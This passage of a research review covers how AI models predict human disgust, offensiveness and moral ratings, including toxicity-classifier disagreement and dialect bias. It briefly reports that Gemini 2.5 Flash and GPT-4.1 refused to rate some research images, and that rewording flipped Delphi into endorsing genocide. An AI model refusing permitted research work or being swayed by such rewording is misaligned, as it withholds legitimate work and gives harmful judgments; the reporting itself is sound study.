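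*Visual Affect Analysis* has more recent results for disgust itself. The researchers tested models on two established sets of pictures, IAPS and NAPS, and on LAI-GAI, a newer set of AI-generated images. Roughly 40 to 70 people had rated each picture for how strongly it made them feel each emotion. The models predicted the average person's rating, and the researchers averaged 50 answers from each model. The table shows the correlations between these averages and the human ratings for Gemini 3 Flash, which had the best average on all three sets. The numbers in parentheses are the correlations between the ratings from two halves of the human raters, which the researchers did not have for NAPS.

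| Emotion | AI-generated images | IAPS | NAPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.96 (0.98) | 0.86 (0.97) | 0.92 |
| Fear | 0.93 (0.97) | 0.88 (0.95) | 0.90 |
| Sadness | 0.96 (0.98) | 0.87 (0.97) | 0.94 |
| Joy or happiness | 0.95 (0.97) | 0.87 (0.96) | 0.93 |
| Anger | 0.88 (0.97) | 0.84 (0.96) | 0.84 |
| Surprise | not rated | 0.59 (0.92) | 0.82 |

The square root of the agreement between halves gives a limit of about 0.99 for disgust on the AI-generated images and 0.985 on IAPS. Gemini 3 Flash therefore reached about 97% of the limit on the AI-generated images and 87% on IAPS. The AI-generated images are probably easier because their makers designed each one to evoke a particular emotion. Many of the IAPS pictures are more ambiguous.

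The researchers expected disgust and fear to be easier to predict than surprise because these emotions depend more on what is visible in the picture. Surprise depends on what the viewer expected, and anger often depends on who is to blame. If that explanation is right, the high score for disgust is weak evidence about moral disgust, which also depends on who did what.

Easy contrasts may also have raised these correlations, as in the example of professional and failed jokes. Disgust was the strongest emotion for only 35 of the 480 AI-generated images. As a hypothetical example, suppose those 35 had an average disgust rating of 5 with a standard deviation of 0.8, and the other 445 had an average of 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. A program that only sorted the images into these two groups, giving an infected wound the same rating as a moldy sandwich, would reach a correlation of 0.87.

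Some models also blocked certain pictures instead of rating them. Gemini 2.5 Flash blocked 88 across the three sets, and GPT-4.1 blocked 34, all from IAPS. The blocked pictures were probably more intense than the rest, so these two models were tested on a somewhat different set. GPT-4.1 had the highest correlation for disgust on IAPS, at 0.88, but that figure covers only the pictures it didn't block. The newer Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 blocked none.

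#### Why rare labels lower scores

The same researchers also asked 16 models to name the emotion people had felt most strongly for each image. The models' average F1 score for disgust was 76% on the AI-generated images, 73% on NAPS and 49% on IAPS. On the same three sets, the average scores for fear were 76%, 59% and 52%, and for anger only 34%, 12% and 12%.

These scores look much worse than the correlations, partly because F1 falls when a label is rare. Suppose a model recognizes 80% of disgusting pictures and wrongly calls 5% of the others disgusting. The model's ability stays the same in every row of this table:

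| Share of pictures that are disgusting | Correct detections per 1,000 pictures | False alarms per 1,000 pictures | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 25 | 0.86 |
| 10% | 80 | 45 | 0.71 |
| 1% | 8 | about 50 | 0.24 |

When disgust is rare, even a low false alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections. Disgust scores on ordinary social media posts, few of which express disgust, are therefore not comparable with scores on a set that researchers filled with disgusting pictures.

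Keeping only the strongest emotion also ignores how close the other emotions came. If a picture of an injured dog gets an average of 5.2 for sadness and 5.1 for disgust, a model that answers "disgust" is marked wrong. On IAPS, Gemini 3 Flash identified none of the 22 pictures for which anger was the strongest emotion, so its F1 score for anger was 0, even though its ratings of anger correlated with people's at 0.84.

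Rarity can't explain all the differences in the scores for disgust. Disgust was the strongest emotion in 7% of the AI-generated images, 10% of IAPS and 17% of NAPS, but the models did best on the AI-generated images, where it was rarest. The IAPS pictures must be harder for some other reason, such as mixing several emotions.

#### Objects as proxies for disgust

In *EmoSet* (2023), a large collection of images with emotion labels, caterpillars, snakes and waste containers are among the objects associated with disgust. A model could use these objects as proxies for disgust and still be right about most pictures, but it would fail on a child's drawing of a caterpillar or a clean-looking plate of food that somebody has sneezed on.

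Bhattacharyya and Wang (2025), in *Evaluating Vision-Language Models for Emotion Recognition*, made a test from pictures that are harder to classify. They fine-tuned a vision network on EmoSet, and it reached an F1 score of 0.91 over all eight emotions. They then selected from the pictures that the network had misclassified or had classified with low confidence. GPT-4o scored only 0.50 on these. Some of the pictures may have been mislabeled, since a correct prediction counts as an error when the label is wrong. The test also covers all eight emotions together, so it gives only indirect evidence about disgust.

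Video makes the limits of visual cues easier to see. *Correspondence of high-dimensional emotion structures elicited by video clips* (Asanuma, Koide-Majima and colleagues, 2025) tested how well Gemini 2.0 Flash could predict people's ratings of 2,184 short clips on 34 emotions. Gemini correctly predicted disgust at insects gathering in dirty places and at a needle piercing skin. But its worst predictions included those for clips of someone throwing a brick into a swarm of insects and of tentacles on a grill. People were unsure what to feel about some of these clips, and whether they find grilled tentacles disgusting may depend on what they are used to eating.

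In another set of clips, a man kisses a pregnant woman on the neck and then repeatedly pushes her against a wall. Viewers reported negative emotions, but Gemini 2.0 Flash predicted "romantic" and "sexy". It had apparently recognized the kiss and missed the violence. A model that makes this mistake will also miss disgust at what people do to each other, although it may be good at predicting disgust at things like maggots. Gemini 2.0 Flash is quite old by now, and newer models may well understand such scenes better.

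Asanuma and colleagues also measured agreement among people on that second set. For each clip, they correlated the ratings across 80 emotions. The average correlation was 0.31 between two groups of people and 0.37 between Gemini and people. The human figure is a weak standard for comparison because each group had only two people per emotion. Both figures also combine all the emotions, so they don't show how well people agreed with each other, or Gemini with people, about disgust.

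### Predicting disgust at words

Language models can also rate words. Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli*, used a set of English words that people had rated for happiness, anger, sadness, fear and disgust. They ran GPT-4o twenty times with nearly the same instructions the people had received and averaged its answers. The correlations with people's average ratings were between 0.89 and 0.93 for the five emotions, including disgust, and 0.79 for arousal.

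Ogg and colleagues don't compare these scores with an agreement limit. GPT-4o may also have seen the human ratings in training, since they date from 2007. The researchers found that GPT-4o's ratings varied less across its twenty runs than ratings did between people, so running one model many times is a poor way to estimate how much people disagree.

Ratings of single words also mix physical and moral disgust. People might find both *maggot* and *traitor* disgusting, the first because it suggests rotting meat and the second because they despise treachery. A model could predict both ratings just by knowing which words people use when they are revolted or outraged. A better test of moral disgust would use passages that describe the same act with and without a fact that makes it wrong.

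### How much people differ

As with beauty, individuals agree less than averages do. For the AI-generated images, with about 60 raters per image, the average ratings from the two halves of the raters correlated at 0.98. If that figure is the reliability of the whole group's average, reversing the Spearman–Brown formula gives a correlation of about 0.45 between two individuals. If it is the plain correlation between two groups of 30, the result is 0.62. For IAPS, the same calculations give 0.35 and 0.52. A model that perfectly predicted the average reaction but not individual differences could therefore have a correlation of between 0.59 and 0.79 with one person's disgust ratings. These estimates are rough because small amounts of rounding in the published figures change them noticeably.

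People disagree partly because they differ in *disgust sensitivity*, which is how strongly a person tends to react to disgusting things in general. Questionnaires measure it, and people's scores are quite stable over time. In *Pupillary reactions depend on disgust sensitivity in conceptual pavlovian disgust conditioning* (2025), researchers taught people to associate one category of stimuli, but not another, with something disgusting. People's questionnaire scores predicted how much disgust they reported in all three phases of the experiment, but the extra disgust at the first category was about the same in sensitive and less sensitive people.

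In that experiment, a sensitivity score helped predict how strong a person's disgust would be, but not which category they would find worse. Similarly, some people rate photographs more generously than others. But disgust sensitivity involves more than giving high ratings. Tybur and colleagues explain that sensitive people also avoid more activities, people and foods.

People's sensitivity to disgust is hard to guess from their background. Tybur and colleagues describe a study of female Finnish twins in which identical twins' scores for pathogen disgust correlated at 0.49 and non-identical twins' at 0.23. The researchers attributed half of the variation to genes, half to experiences that twins don't share, and none to the home they grew up in. This counts against the popular idea that children learn how strongly to react by watching their parents, although they may still learn from them which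 things are disgusting.

Nationality doesn't seem to help much either in predicting what disgusts people. In a study of more than 11,000 people from 30 nations, people from countries with more infectious disease were no more sensitive to disgust. In another, with 30,839 people, ratings of disgusting pictures did not vary across nine regions of the world. Tybur and colleagues suggest why more disease might not make people more sensitive. Suppose a sensitive person has a 1% chance of touching each source of infection they encounter, and a less sensitive person has a 5% chance. With one source a day, they have a 7% and a 30% chance of touching one within a week. With fifty a day, both are almost certain to touch one, so the sensitive person gives up food and company for very little protection.

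This may be why telling models who the viewer was did not help. In a small pilot for *Visual Affect Analysis*, the researchers gave two models each rater's age, gender and country. With this information, Gemma 3's predictions of disgust matched people's ratings less well, with a Cohen's d of −0.21 (a difference in standard deviations, where 0.2 counts as small). The researchers say that a pilot with two models and one set of images can't support strong conclusions.

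A better approach might be to train a model on a person's earlier ratings of disgusting things, as Ryu and Yanaka did with artworks. Nobody seems to have tested this for disgust, so we don't know how much those ratings would help. *Rotten to the core* describes a neuroscience model that predicts felt disgust from activity across the whole brain, which worked better than using any single region. But the person must already be looking at the disgusting thing during the scan, so the model can't predict in advance what will disgust them.

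### Whether disgust makes moral judgments harsher

If feeling disgusted made people judge acts more harshly, a model would have to understand disgust to predict moral judgments well. Psychologists have tested this claim, called the *amplification hypothesis*, by making people feel disgust unrelated to the act they are judging. In the first published experiment, Wheatley and Haidt hypnotized people to feel a pang of disgust when they read an ordinary word, either "take" or "often". The participants rated misdeeds as worse when the description contained their word. Other experiments have induced disgust with dirty desks, bitter drinks and fart spray.

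Landy and Goodwin combined 50 such studies and found an average effect of only d = 0.11. It was 0.17 in the published studies and 0.03 in the unpublished ones, which suggests that researchers were more likely to publish when they found an effect. When Landy and Goodwin corrected the published results for this bias, the effect vanished (d = −0.01). They add that flaws in many of the experiments make even 0.11 an upper bound.

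*Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality* (Salvo, Ottaviani and Mancini, 2025), a newer meta-analysis of 101 studies, found a larger effect of 0.40, on nearly the same scale as Cohen's d. But 40 of the studies measured how sensitive people were to disgust instead of making them feel it, so they can't show that disgust caused the harsher judgments. The other 61 had an average effect of 0.30. The meta-analysis left out unpublished studies and included some that measured political or religious attitudes. It found little sign of publication bias, but results varied widely between studies. The effect was 0.43 in Western countries and 0.06 in Eastern ones. Disgusting tastes, smells and other sensations had an effect of 0.41, while dirty surroundings had almost none.

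People who are easily disgusted tend to make harsher moral judgments. *Specificity Versus Generality* (Donner, Azaad and colleagues, 2023) puts the correlation at 0.23, using data from 72,443 people, so disgust sensitivity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in how harshly people judge. The direction of the relationship may depend on the kind of disgust. In *Individual Differences in Moral Disgust Do Not Predict Utilitarian Judgments*, people more prone to sexual disgust were less willing to accept harming one person to save several. Those more prone to pathogen disgust were slightly more willing, but only in one of two analyses.

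Landy and Goodwin also describe a study that compared disgust directly with beliefs about harm. People judged how immoral it was to spit into a napkin at a dinner party. Their beliefs about whether the spitting had negatively affected someone predicted these judgments better than their disgust did.

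## Offensiveness: predicting which remarks offend, and whom

Language models can predict how offensive people on average find a remark, often better than a single annotator can. They are worse at predicting how people will disagree about a remark, and most toxicity classifiers aren't designed to, because they give one answer for everybody. This matters more for offensiveness than for beauty, where misjudging someone's taste in paintings only leads to dull recommendations. When a moderation model misjudges what a minority finds insulting, the insults stay online, and members of the minority can have their posts removed if the model mistakes their way of talking for abuse.

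### Three questions about one remark

Being offended by a remark, expecting others to be offended, and judging that it breaks a rule are three different things. Suppose someone swears in a forum post while complaining about mosquito bites. Most readers won't mind, many can imagine a reader who would, and the post breaks the rules if the forum bans swearing. Someone who writes that they prefer not to have a Black doctor breaks no rule against swearing, but offends a lot of people.

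Both examples come from *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), a study of how people's identities and beliefs affect their ratings. The researchers asked annotators for a reaction (how offensive a post seemed "to you"), a prediction about other people (how offensive it could seem "to anyone"), and a judgment by a standard (how racist it was in their opinion). The first two ratings correlated so highly that the researchers averaged them into a single score.

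Answers can correlate highly and still differ in level. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) asked people whether tweets were offensive to them and whether the tweets could be offensive to anyone. For tweets in African American English, people answered "yes" 26.9% of the time about themselves and 42.5% of the time about anyone. Across all the tweets, annotators also agreed with each other more about "anyone" (a kappa of 0.48) than about themselves (0.30). A dataset built on the "anyone" question will therefore have more remarks labelled offensive and look more reliable, even if the same people read the same tweets. Its labels are also guesses about other people, which may be wrong.

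In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Black participants found racially prejudiced posts slightly more offensive than White participants did, but the two groups didn't differ significantly in how racist they found the posts. People can agree that a remark violates a standard and still differ in how much it bothers them.

Many datasets give annotators a detailed definition of hate speech or toxicity, which makes the task more like applying a rule. But *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes a study in which a definition of hate speech did little to improve agreement. It also mentions that the expert moderators of a popular Reddit forum disagreed with each other on 29% of removed posts. People who agree on a rule may still disagree about what counts as, for example, "harassment".

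### Who disagrees, and about what

People often agree that a remark is harmless but rarely all agree that one is hateful. Gordon and colleagues describe a collection of about 24,000 tweets in which 5% were called hate speech by most annotators, but only 1.3% by all of them.

In the first experiment in *Annotators with Attitudes*, 641 Americans rated the same 15 posts and answered questions about their beliefs. The table shows how strongly each trait correlated with finding the anti-Black posts offensive. The last column converts each correlation into the share of the differences between people's ratings that the trait could account for by itself. The traits overlap, so the shares can't be added together.

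| Trait of the annotator | Association with finding anti-Black posts offensive | Approximate share of differences |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | r = −0.51 | 26% |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | r = 0.45 | 20% |
| Support for the freedom to offend | r = −0.39 | 16% |
| Conservative politics | r = −0.37 | 14% |
| Being a woman rather than a man | d = 0.32 | 2.5% |
| Being Black rather than White | d = 0.30 | 1% |

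Beliefs predicted the ratings far better than race or gender did. Race accounts for so little partly because only 13% of the participants were Black, and partly because the groups' average ratings were close, at 3.85 and 3.59 out of 5. The result for racist beliefs isn't very surprising, since the questionnaire asked, for example, whether minorities demand too much. Someone who thinks so will naturally object less to a post that says something similar. Asking about beliefs helps predict the ratings, but it doesn't explain where the beliefs or the ratings come from.

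In a second experiment, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six people rating each post. The associations were weaker and fewer were significant, but people with racist beliefs again found anti-Black posts less offensive.

People who took less offense at one kind of post often took more offense at another. Conservative participants found anti-Black posts less offensive but swearing more offensive. In the second experiment, they also found posts in African American English more offensive. Participants with more traditional values tended to find swearing more offensive too (r = 0.25). A single score for how easily someone takes offense would miss these differences, so a model has to learn which kinds of remarks offend each person.

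Since beliefs matter so much, some disagreements about offensiveness are probably moral disagreements. To collect data on this, Davani and colleagues (2024) asked people from eight cultural regions to rate offensive language and answer a questionnaire about their moral values. Researchers can therefore consider each annotator's values as well as their demographic group.

### Rescoring toxicity classifiers

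By 2021, the best toxicity classifiers had near-perfect scores on a popular dataset from Jigsaw, a Google unit. Four to ten people had judged whether each of its 1.8 million comments was toxic. The classifiers reached a *ROC AUC* of about 0.95, which means they gave a randomly chosen toxic comment a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one about 95% of the time. Guessing would do so half the time.

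These scores were calculated with the majority's label as the correct answer. Gordon and colleagues asked how well the classifiers would do if every annotator's own opinion counted. They first had to separate real disagreement from mistakes, such as clicking the wrong button. They defined a person's *primary label* as the answer the person would give most often if they judged the same comment many times without remembering their earlier answers.

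#### Removing the noise

Let p be the probability that an answer differs from the person's primary label. If someone judges a comment twice, the two answers differ when exactly one of them is a slip. The probability of this is

> r = 2p(1 − p)

Researchers can observe r directly when people have judged the same comment twice, and solve for p:

> p = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

The Jigsaw dataset has about 100,000 repeated judgments, but hardly anyone judged the same comment more than twice. Gordon and colleagues therefore grouped comments by how the votes had split and estimated p for each group. In the group where 55 to 60% of annotators had voted the same way, people changed their answer 29.1% of the time, so p is about 0.177.

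Suppose six out of ten people call a comment from this group toxic. Let t be the share of people whose primary label is "toxic". The observed "toxic" votes come from people who think so and answer correctly, and from people who don't think so but slip:

> 0.60 = t × 0.823 + (1 − t) × 0.177
>
> t = (0.60 − 0.177) / (1 − 2 × 0.177) = 0.65

The split changes only from 60:40 to 65:35, so most of the disagreement is real. But if nine out of ten people called a comment toxic and p were 0.1, the same calculation would give t = 1, meaning that slips alone would explain the one dissenting vote.

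Finally, they drew ten labels for each comment from these corrected shares and scored classifiers against all ten. They tested a real classifier with a popular design from Jigsaw's public competition, and a hypothetical one that always gives the majority's label.

| Classifier | ROC AUC against majority labels | ROC AUC against individual opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Real classifier | 0.973 | 0.726 |
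| Perfect predictor of the majority's label | 1 | 0.734 |

A classifier that always predicted the majority's label correctly would still score only 0.734 when tested against individuals' labels. It would also detect only 49.4% of the cases in which a person's primary label was "toxic", because in the rest that person was in the minority.

Gordon and colleagues also applied the method to other tasks. A perfect predictor of the majority's label would match 99.7% of individual answers about which meaning a word has in a sentence, 91.1% about what a small photograph shows, 79.5% about how adult a web page is, and 62.6% about how credible an article is. The majority label is a good target when people nearly always agree, but a poor one for toxicity.

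#### How firm the limit is

The agreement limit of 0.734 applies to a system that has to make one yes-or-no decision for everybody, such as whether to delete a comment. It isn't quite a limit on ROC AUC, although Gordon and colleagues describe it as the best possible score. The imaginary classifier outputs only "toxic" or "not toxic", and a model can get a higher ROC AUC by ranking comments more finely. Suppose half of the comments offend nobody, and 40% of people find each of the others toxic. A classifier that follows the majority labels every comment "not toxic" and scores 0.5. A classifier that rates each comment by the share of people who find it toxic scores 0.81 against the same individuals' judgements.

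The noise correction is also approximate. A second method, which doesn't need repeated judgments, estimated more noise and gave a score of 0.806 instead of 0.734. Gordon and colleagues checked the main method on 577 comments that some people had judged at least three times, and found that it brought the ROC AUC 35.5% closer to the score based on those people's most common answers. If it fell short by as much on the whole dataset, the true score would be about 0.80, which is still far below 1.

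### How well language models predict the average

More recent language models can rate offensiveness without training on a particular dataset. Alipour, Sen and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions*, gave GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash the same questions human annotators had answered for five datasets, with about 220,000 labels in total. Three of the datasets covered offensiveness and two covered hate speech.

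The models' answers correlated with the combined human labels at 0.47 to 0.85, depending on the model and dataset. On three of the five datasets, the models matched the combined label better than individual annotators matched the combined label of the other annotators. On the other two, they did about as well. As with jokes, matching a single annotator is a low standard. Alipour and colleagues don't give the agreement limits, so we can't tell how much better a model could do. Both models were small and cheap, even for 2024.

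#### Whose average the models match

Earlier studies disagreed about which group's views language models match best. One study used POPQUORN, a dataset that records annotators' backgrounds, and found that models best matched the views of White people and women. Another study of the same dataset didn't find a closer match with women. On a different dataset, GPT-4 seemed to match Asian Americans' views best, and on DICES, which covers the safety of conversations, it showed no clear demographic pattern.

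The only difference Alipour and colleagues found in all five datasets was that the models agreed less with Black annotators than with White ones. On POPQUORN, for example, GPT-4o mini's ratings had a correlation of 0.42 with the average rating from Black annotators and 0.67 with the average from White annotators.

That gap probably exaggerates the difference in how well the model has learned the two groups' views. Only 13% of POPQUORN's annotators were Black and 79% were White, so the average for Black annotators usually comes from fewer people, which lowers the highest agreement a model could reach with it.

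Alipour and colleagues also analyzed individual labels, which avoids this problem. The models gave exactly the same label as a person about 60% of the time. After adjusting for several other factors, the researchers still found less agreement with Black annotators, with an estimated effect equivalent to a drop from 60% to about 57%. This difference is small for one label, but it could affect many people on a large website because the errors mostly go in the same direction.

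Race, gender and the choice of dataset together did little to explain whether a model matched a person's label, with a pseudo-R² of 0.015, where 0 means no improvement over guessing at the overall rate. Adding the other factors raised it to 0.213. The models matched people less often on posts that divided annotators. They matched more often when an annotator took offense more easily than others who read the same post, perhaps because developers train models to avoid offensive language. If a dataset includes many easily offended women, a model can therefore look as if it shares women's views in particular. Some of the added factors depend on the annotators' own labels, however, so 0.213 doesn't measure how well one could predict a match in advance.

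### Predicting how people will split

If 55% of people find a remark offensive and 45% don't, an accurate model would report that split. Even when a classifier is trained only on majority labels, its confidence partly reflects such disagreement. *Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model* (2024) found in three datasets of social media posts that toxicity classifiers were less confident about posts that annotators disagreed about more. But low confidence doesn't show who would be offended, and it can have other causes, such as unusual spelling.

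In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested whether training language models to reason helps them predict how much people will disagree about a label. They asked models directly what percentage of people would give a certain label, using posts labeled for hate speech, three sets of labels for emotions in text, and people's preferences between chatbot answers. Developers train models to reason by rewarding correct answers to problems that a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. Ni and colleagues compared the DeepSeek-R1 family, which learned to reason this way, with similar models trained on human preferences instead.

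The tests used random items and contested ones, where between a third and half of the annotators disagreed with the majority. The reasoning-trained models were better than the preference-trained models at predicting how annotators split in 62% of comparisons on random items, but in only 18% on contested ones. Making the reasoning-trained models think for longer rarely helped significantly. Asking the preference-trained models to reason step by step before answering did help, so the problem seems to come from the training rather than from reasoning itself.

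The results for hate speech are less clear than these overall figures suggest. The next table gives average results for models of different sizes, prompted without examples, and for a much smaller model that Ni and colleagues fine-tuned on human labels. The correlation shows how well a model predicted which posts people disagree about. The error is the average difference between the predicted and actual share of people who called a post hateful.

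| Model | Correlation, random posts | Error, random posts | Error, contested posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference-trained, answering directly | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Preference-trained, reasoning step by step | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Reasoning-trained | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Small fine-tuned model (DeBERTa-V3) | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.26 |

The reasoning-trained models often did better than the others on random posts, and did only slightly worse than step-by-step reasoning on contested posts. Reasoning training was more clearly harmful in the other tasks. The small fine-tuned model was the best on random posts and the worst on contested ones.

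The models all do poorly on contested posts. Annotators split between 50:50 and 67:33 on every such post, so a program that always answered "50%" would be off by at most 0.17. That program would do badly on random posts, most of which nobody finds hateful. The models' main difficulty is recognizing which posts are contested.

Ni and colleagues also read the models' reasoning for 40 items on which the reasoning-trained DeepSeek-R1 and the preference-trained DeepSeek-V3 gave different answers. In 85% of these cases, R1's reasoning focused on the annotation guidelines and treated them as something everyone would apply the same way, while V3's took account of people with different backgrounds. R1 was apparently working out whether the post broke the rule, although the task was to predict how people would judge it. These models date from around the beginning of 2025, and newer ones may do better.

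Larger models improved more at predicting the majority's label than at predicting disagreement. Including five examples in the prompt that showed how people's labels actually split usually improved predictions for hate speech on random posts, but worsened them for people's preferences between chatbot answers. Examples with only combined labels may hide the pattern that the model needs. *Aggregation Artifacts in Subjective Tasks Collapse Large Language Models' Posteriors* argues that combining the labels of people who disagree makes the examples inconsistent, and recommends modeling individuals instead. But it found that combining labels explains only part of the performance gap between prompting a language model and the best specialized methods.

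### Predicting one person's reaction

The simplest way to adapt a toxicity classifier to a person is to change its *threshold*, the score above which it flags a comment. If Ana dislikes rude comments and Ben hardly notices them, the classifier might flag comments that score above 0.4 for Ana and only those above 0.9 for Ben.

*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* compared participants' judgments with those of two classifiers: Perspective, Jigsaw's public toxicity classifier, and the one Instagram used to warn people about their comments. When Perspective rated a comment as 90% likely to be toxic, only half of the participants agreed. Instagram's classifier flagged only 27% of the comments that most participants found toxic. Using each person's own answers to choose a threshold for them improved accuracy by 86%, about four times the 22% improvement from choosing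 one for each demographic group. These are presumably relative improvements, not percentage points.

A personal threshold can make the classifier stricter or more lenient, but the ranking of comments stays the same for everyone. If swearing scores 0.7 and a polite racist remark scores 0.5, no threshold will suit someone who minds only the racist remark. *Annotators with Attitudes* suggests that many people are like this, and that many others mind only the swearing.

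A model can learn these differences from patterns in people's past labels, much as a film website learns what its users like. One method gives each annotator and each comment a short list of numbers, and predicts a label from how well the two lists fit together. If Ana has agreed with Carla about forty comments, Carla's opinion of the next one is good evidence about Ana's. Gordon and colleagues used this method for their second estimate of noise. It was wrong about 22% of the labels it hadn't seen, while repeated judgments suggested that only about 12% of labels were noise. It had trouble because many annotators had judged few comments. It also can't predict an opinion that nobody else in the data shares.

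A language model can instead use the text of the remark, so it can predict reactions to remarks that nobody has rated yet. Researchers can fine-tune it on individual labels and include the annotator's ID number in the input, so that it learns what each person tends to object to. They can also include age, gender, race and education, but these should matter much less once the model has been trained on enough of a person's labels. If a woman has already rated fifty remarks, the model can use those ratings instead of her gender to predict whether she minds sexist jokes.

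The evidence on beauty fits this, since adding five traits of the viewer to a hundred past ratings didn't improve the ranking of photographs. Demographic facts are more useful for a new user with no past ratings, but even then they predict one person's judgments poorly. Asking the user a few questions about their beliefs would probably help more, judging by the first experiment in *Annotators with Attitudes*, although many users might not want to tell a website what they think about race.

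Predicting each person's reactions also lets people choose whose reactions count. Gordon and colleagues later developed *jury learning*, in which the person using a classifier selects a group of annotators whose views it should follow. According to Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, content moderators using it chose groups more diverse than the full set of annotators, which changed 14% of the decisions about toxicity. The method shows whose views the classifier is meant to follow, but the moderators still have to defend their choice to everyone they left out.

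### Dialect and identity terms as proxies

Toxicity classifiers have also relied on word associations that harm the people they are supposed to protect. Sap and colleagues report that in 2019, Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%. The second sentence means the same thing in African American English and isn't rude to speakers of the dialect. The classifier had learned that certain words are associated with toxic comments, but not that those words are harmless in some people's speech.

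Sap and colleagues trained classifiers on two widely used datasets of tweets and checked how often the classifiers flagged tweets that the datasets' annotators had labeled harmless. A program estimated each tweet's dialect from its words.

| Training data and error | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| First collection: harmless tweet flagged as offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
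| Second collection: harmless tweet flagged as abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |

Overall accuracy hides this problem. The first classifier correctly classified 94.3% of the tweets in African American English and only 87.5% of those in White-aligned English. It flagged nearly half of the harmless tweets in African American English, but its dataset contained so few of these that the errors had little effect on its accuracy. The researchers who built that dataset had started with terms from a database of hate speech, so the dialect and the label "offensive" were correlated (r = 0.42).

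The same classifier behaved similarly on other tweets. In a large collection, it labeled 38.7% of tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 18.5% of those in White-aligned English. Among tweets by people who had reported their own race, it labeled 20.0% of those by African American authors as offensive, compared with 13.5% of those by White authors.

Words for groups of people can become proxies in the same way. Earlier researchers had found biases against terms such as "woman", "atheist" and "queer". If "queer" appears mostly in insults in the training data, a classifier may flag someone who calls themselves queer. Adding more harmless uses to the training data can correct this error, because annotators will usually label a sentence such as "I'm queer and I love this song" correctly.

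More data won't help if annotators misread the dialect. Sap and colleagues tested this by telling some annotators which dialect a tweet was probably in. The share who said that a tweet in African American English could offend someone fell from 42.5% to 33.1%. When the instructions also encouraged annotators to think about the author's likely race, that share fell to 30.1%, and the share who were offended themselves fell from 26.9% to 18.0%. Some annotators may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced, but others probably understood the tweet better.

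A classifier that perfectly predicts the uninformed annotators' labels will repeat their misunderstandings and still score well, because the test labels contain the same mistakes. Hiring more Black annotators may not be enough to fix this. *Annotators with Attitudes* found no significant difference between Black and White participants in how offensive they rated posts in African American English. It recommends including annotators who speak the dialect or know that its typical words aren't toxic in themselves.

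## Moral judgments measured in the same way

Language models predict the average person's moral rating of a simple act almost perfectly. They do much worse on stories about real conflicts, especially when people disagree about who was in the wrong. In 2026, even frontier models were bad at predicting which societies are more accepting of a behavior.

### Ratings of acts from trivial to atrocious

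The best-known result of this kind comes from *Can AI Language Models Replace Human Participants?* (2023), in which Dillion, Tandon and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate 464 moral scenarios from published psychology studies. Its ratings correlated at 0.95 with people's average ratings. Newer chat models scored even higher in *Value Entanglement* (2026), where correlations with human moral ratings on a set called MoralGrammar68 ranged from 0.97 for Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model from 2024, to 0.99 for GPT-5.4. With so small a gap, tests like this are now of little use for distinguishing weak models from strong ones.

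The scores are so high partly because the acts differ so much. Suppose a third of the scenarios are atrocities with an average rating of −3.5, a third are minor wrongs at −1, and a third are good deeds at 2.5, with a standard deviation of 0.8 within each third. A model that only sorted the scenarios into these three groups would reach a correlation of 0.95, even if it couldn't predict whether people find lying to a friend worse than lying to an employer. The result for GPT-3.5 therefore shows that the model could roughly predict how bad people find various acts, and 464 scenarios are enough to rule out luck. It doesn't show that the model could rank acts of similar severity, identify which acts people disagree about, or predict what any one person thinks.

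Even a high correlation may mean little when it is based on fewer data points. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) compares how people and models judge someone who does or doesn't report wrongdoing. Each of its correlations comes from the averages of four conditions. For ratings of prosocial motives, the uncertainty intervals covered most of the possible range.

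People agree much more about morality than about jokes, at least when the examples vary widely. *The Socio-Moral Image Database (SMID)* has ratings of 2,941 photographs from immoral to moral, with about 35 ratings per photograph. The intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single annotator was 0.40 to 0.60, compared with an alpha of 0.124 for funniness in HaHackathon. A model that had learned the shared judgment perfectly could therefore reach a correlation of 0.63 to 0.77 with one person's ratings and about 0.98 with the average of 35 people's ratings. If written scenarios are similar, GPT-3.5 was already close to the limit for average ratings in 2023.

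With clear-cut stories, people nearly all give the same verdict. The researchers behind *On the limits of the relation of disgust to judgments of immorality* wrote 20 stories that they expected people to find immoral and 20 that they expected people to find moral. People's verdicts matched these expectations 93% and 88% of the time. (The more disgusting stories also seemed more immoral, but so did the more saddening and frightening ones.)

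### Delphi and the effect of rewording

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues introduced Delphi, an early and much-discussed model of moral judgment, in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021). They trained it specifically on moral judgments, using about 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations. Human checkers accepted up to 92.1% of its answers, compared with 52.3% for GPT-3 when given no examples. Delphi could also take some context into account. It called killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save your child okay, and killing a bear to please your child wrong.

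But people who tried Delphi online soon found that adding a pleasant-sounding phrase could reverse its verdict. It even judged genocide acceptable if the question added that this would make everybody happy. The accuracy figure didn't reflect this weakness, probably because the test questions resembled the training data and few of them tried to excuse an atrocity. The journal version, *Investigating Machine Moral Judgement through the Delphi Experiment* (2025), concludes that Delphi handled new situations better than off-the-shelf language models did, but had limited awareness of other cultures and was prone to social biases.

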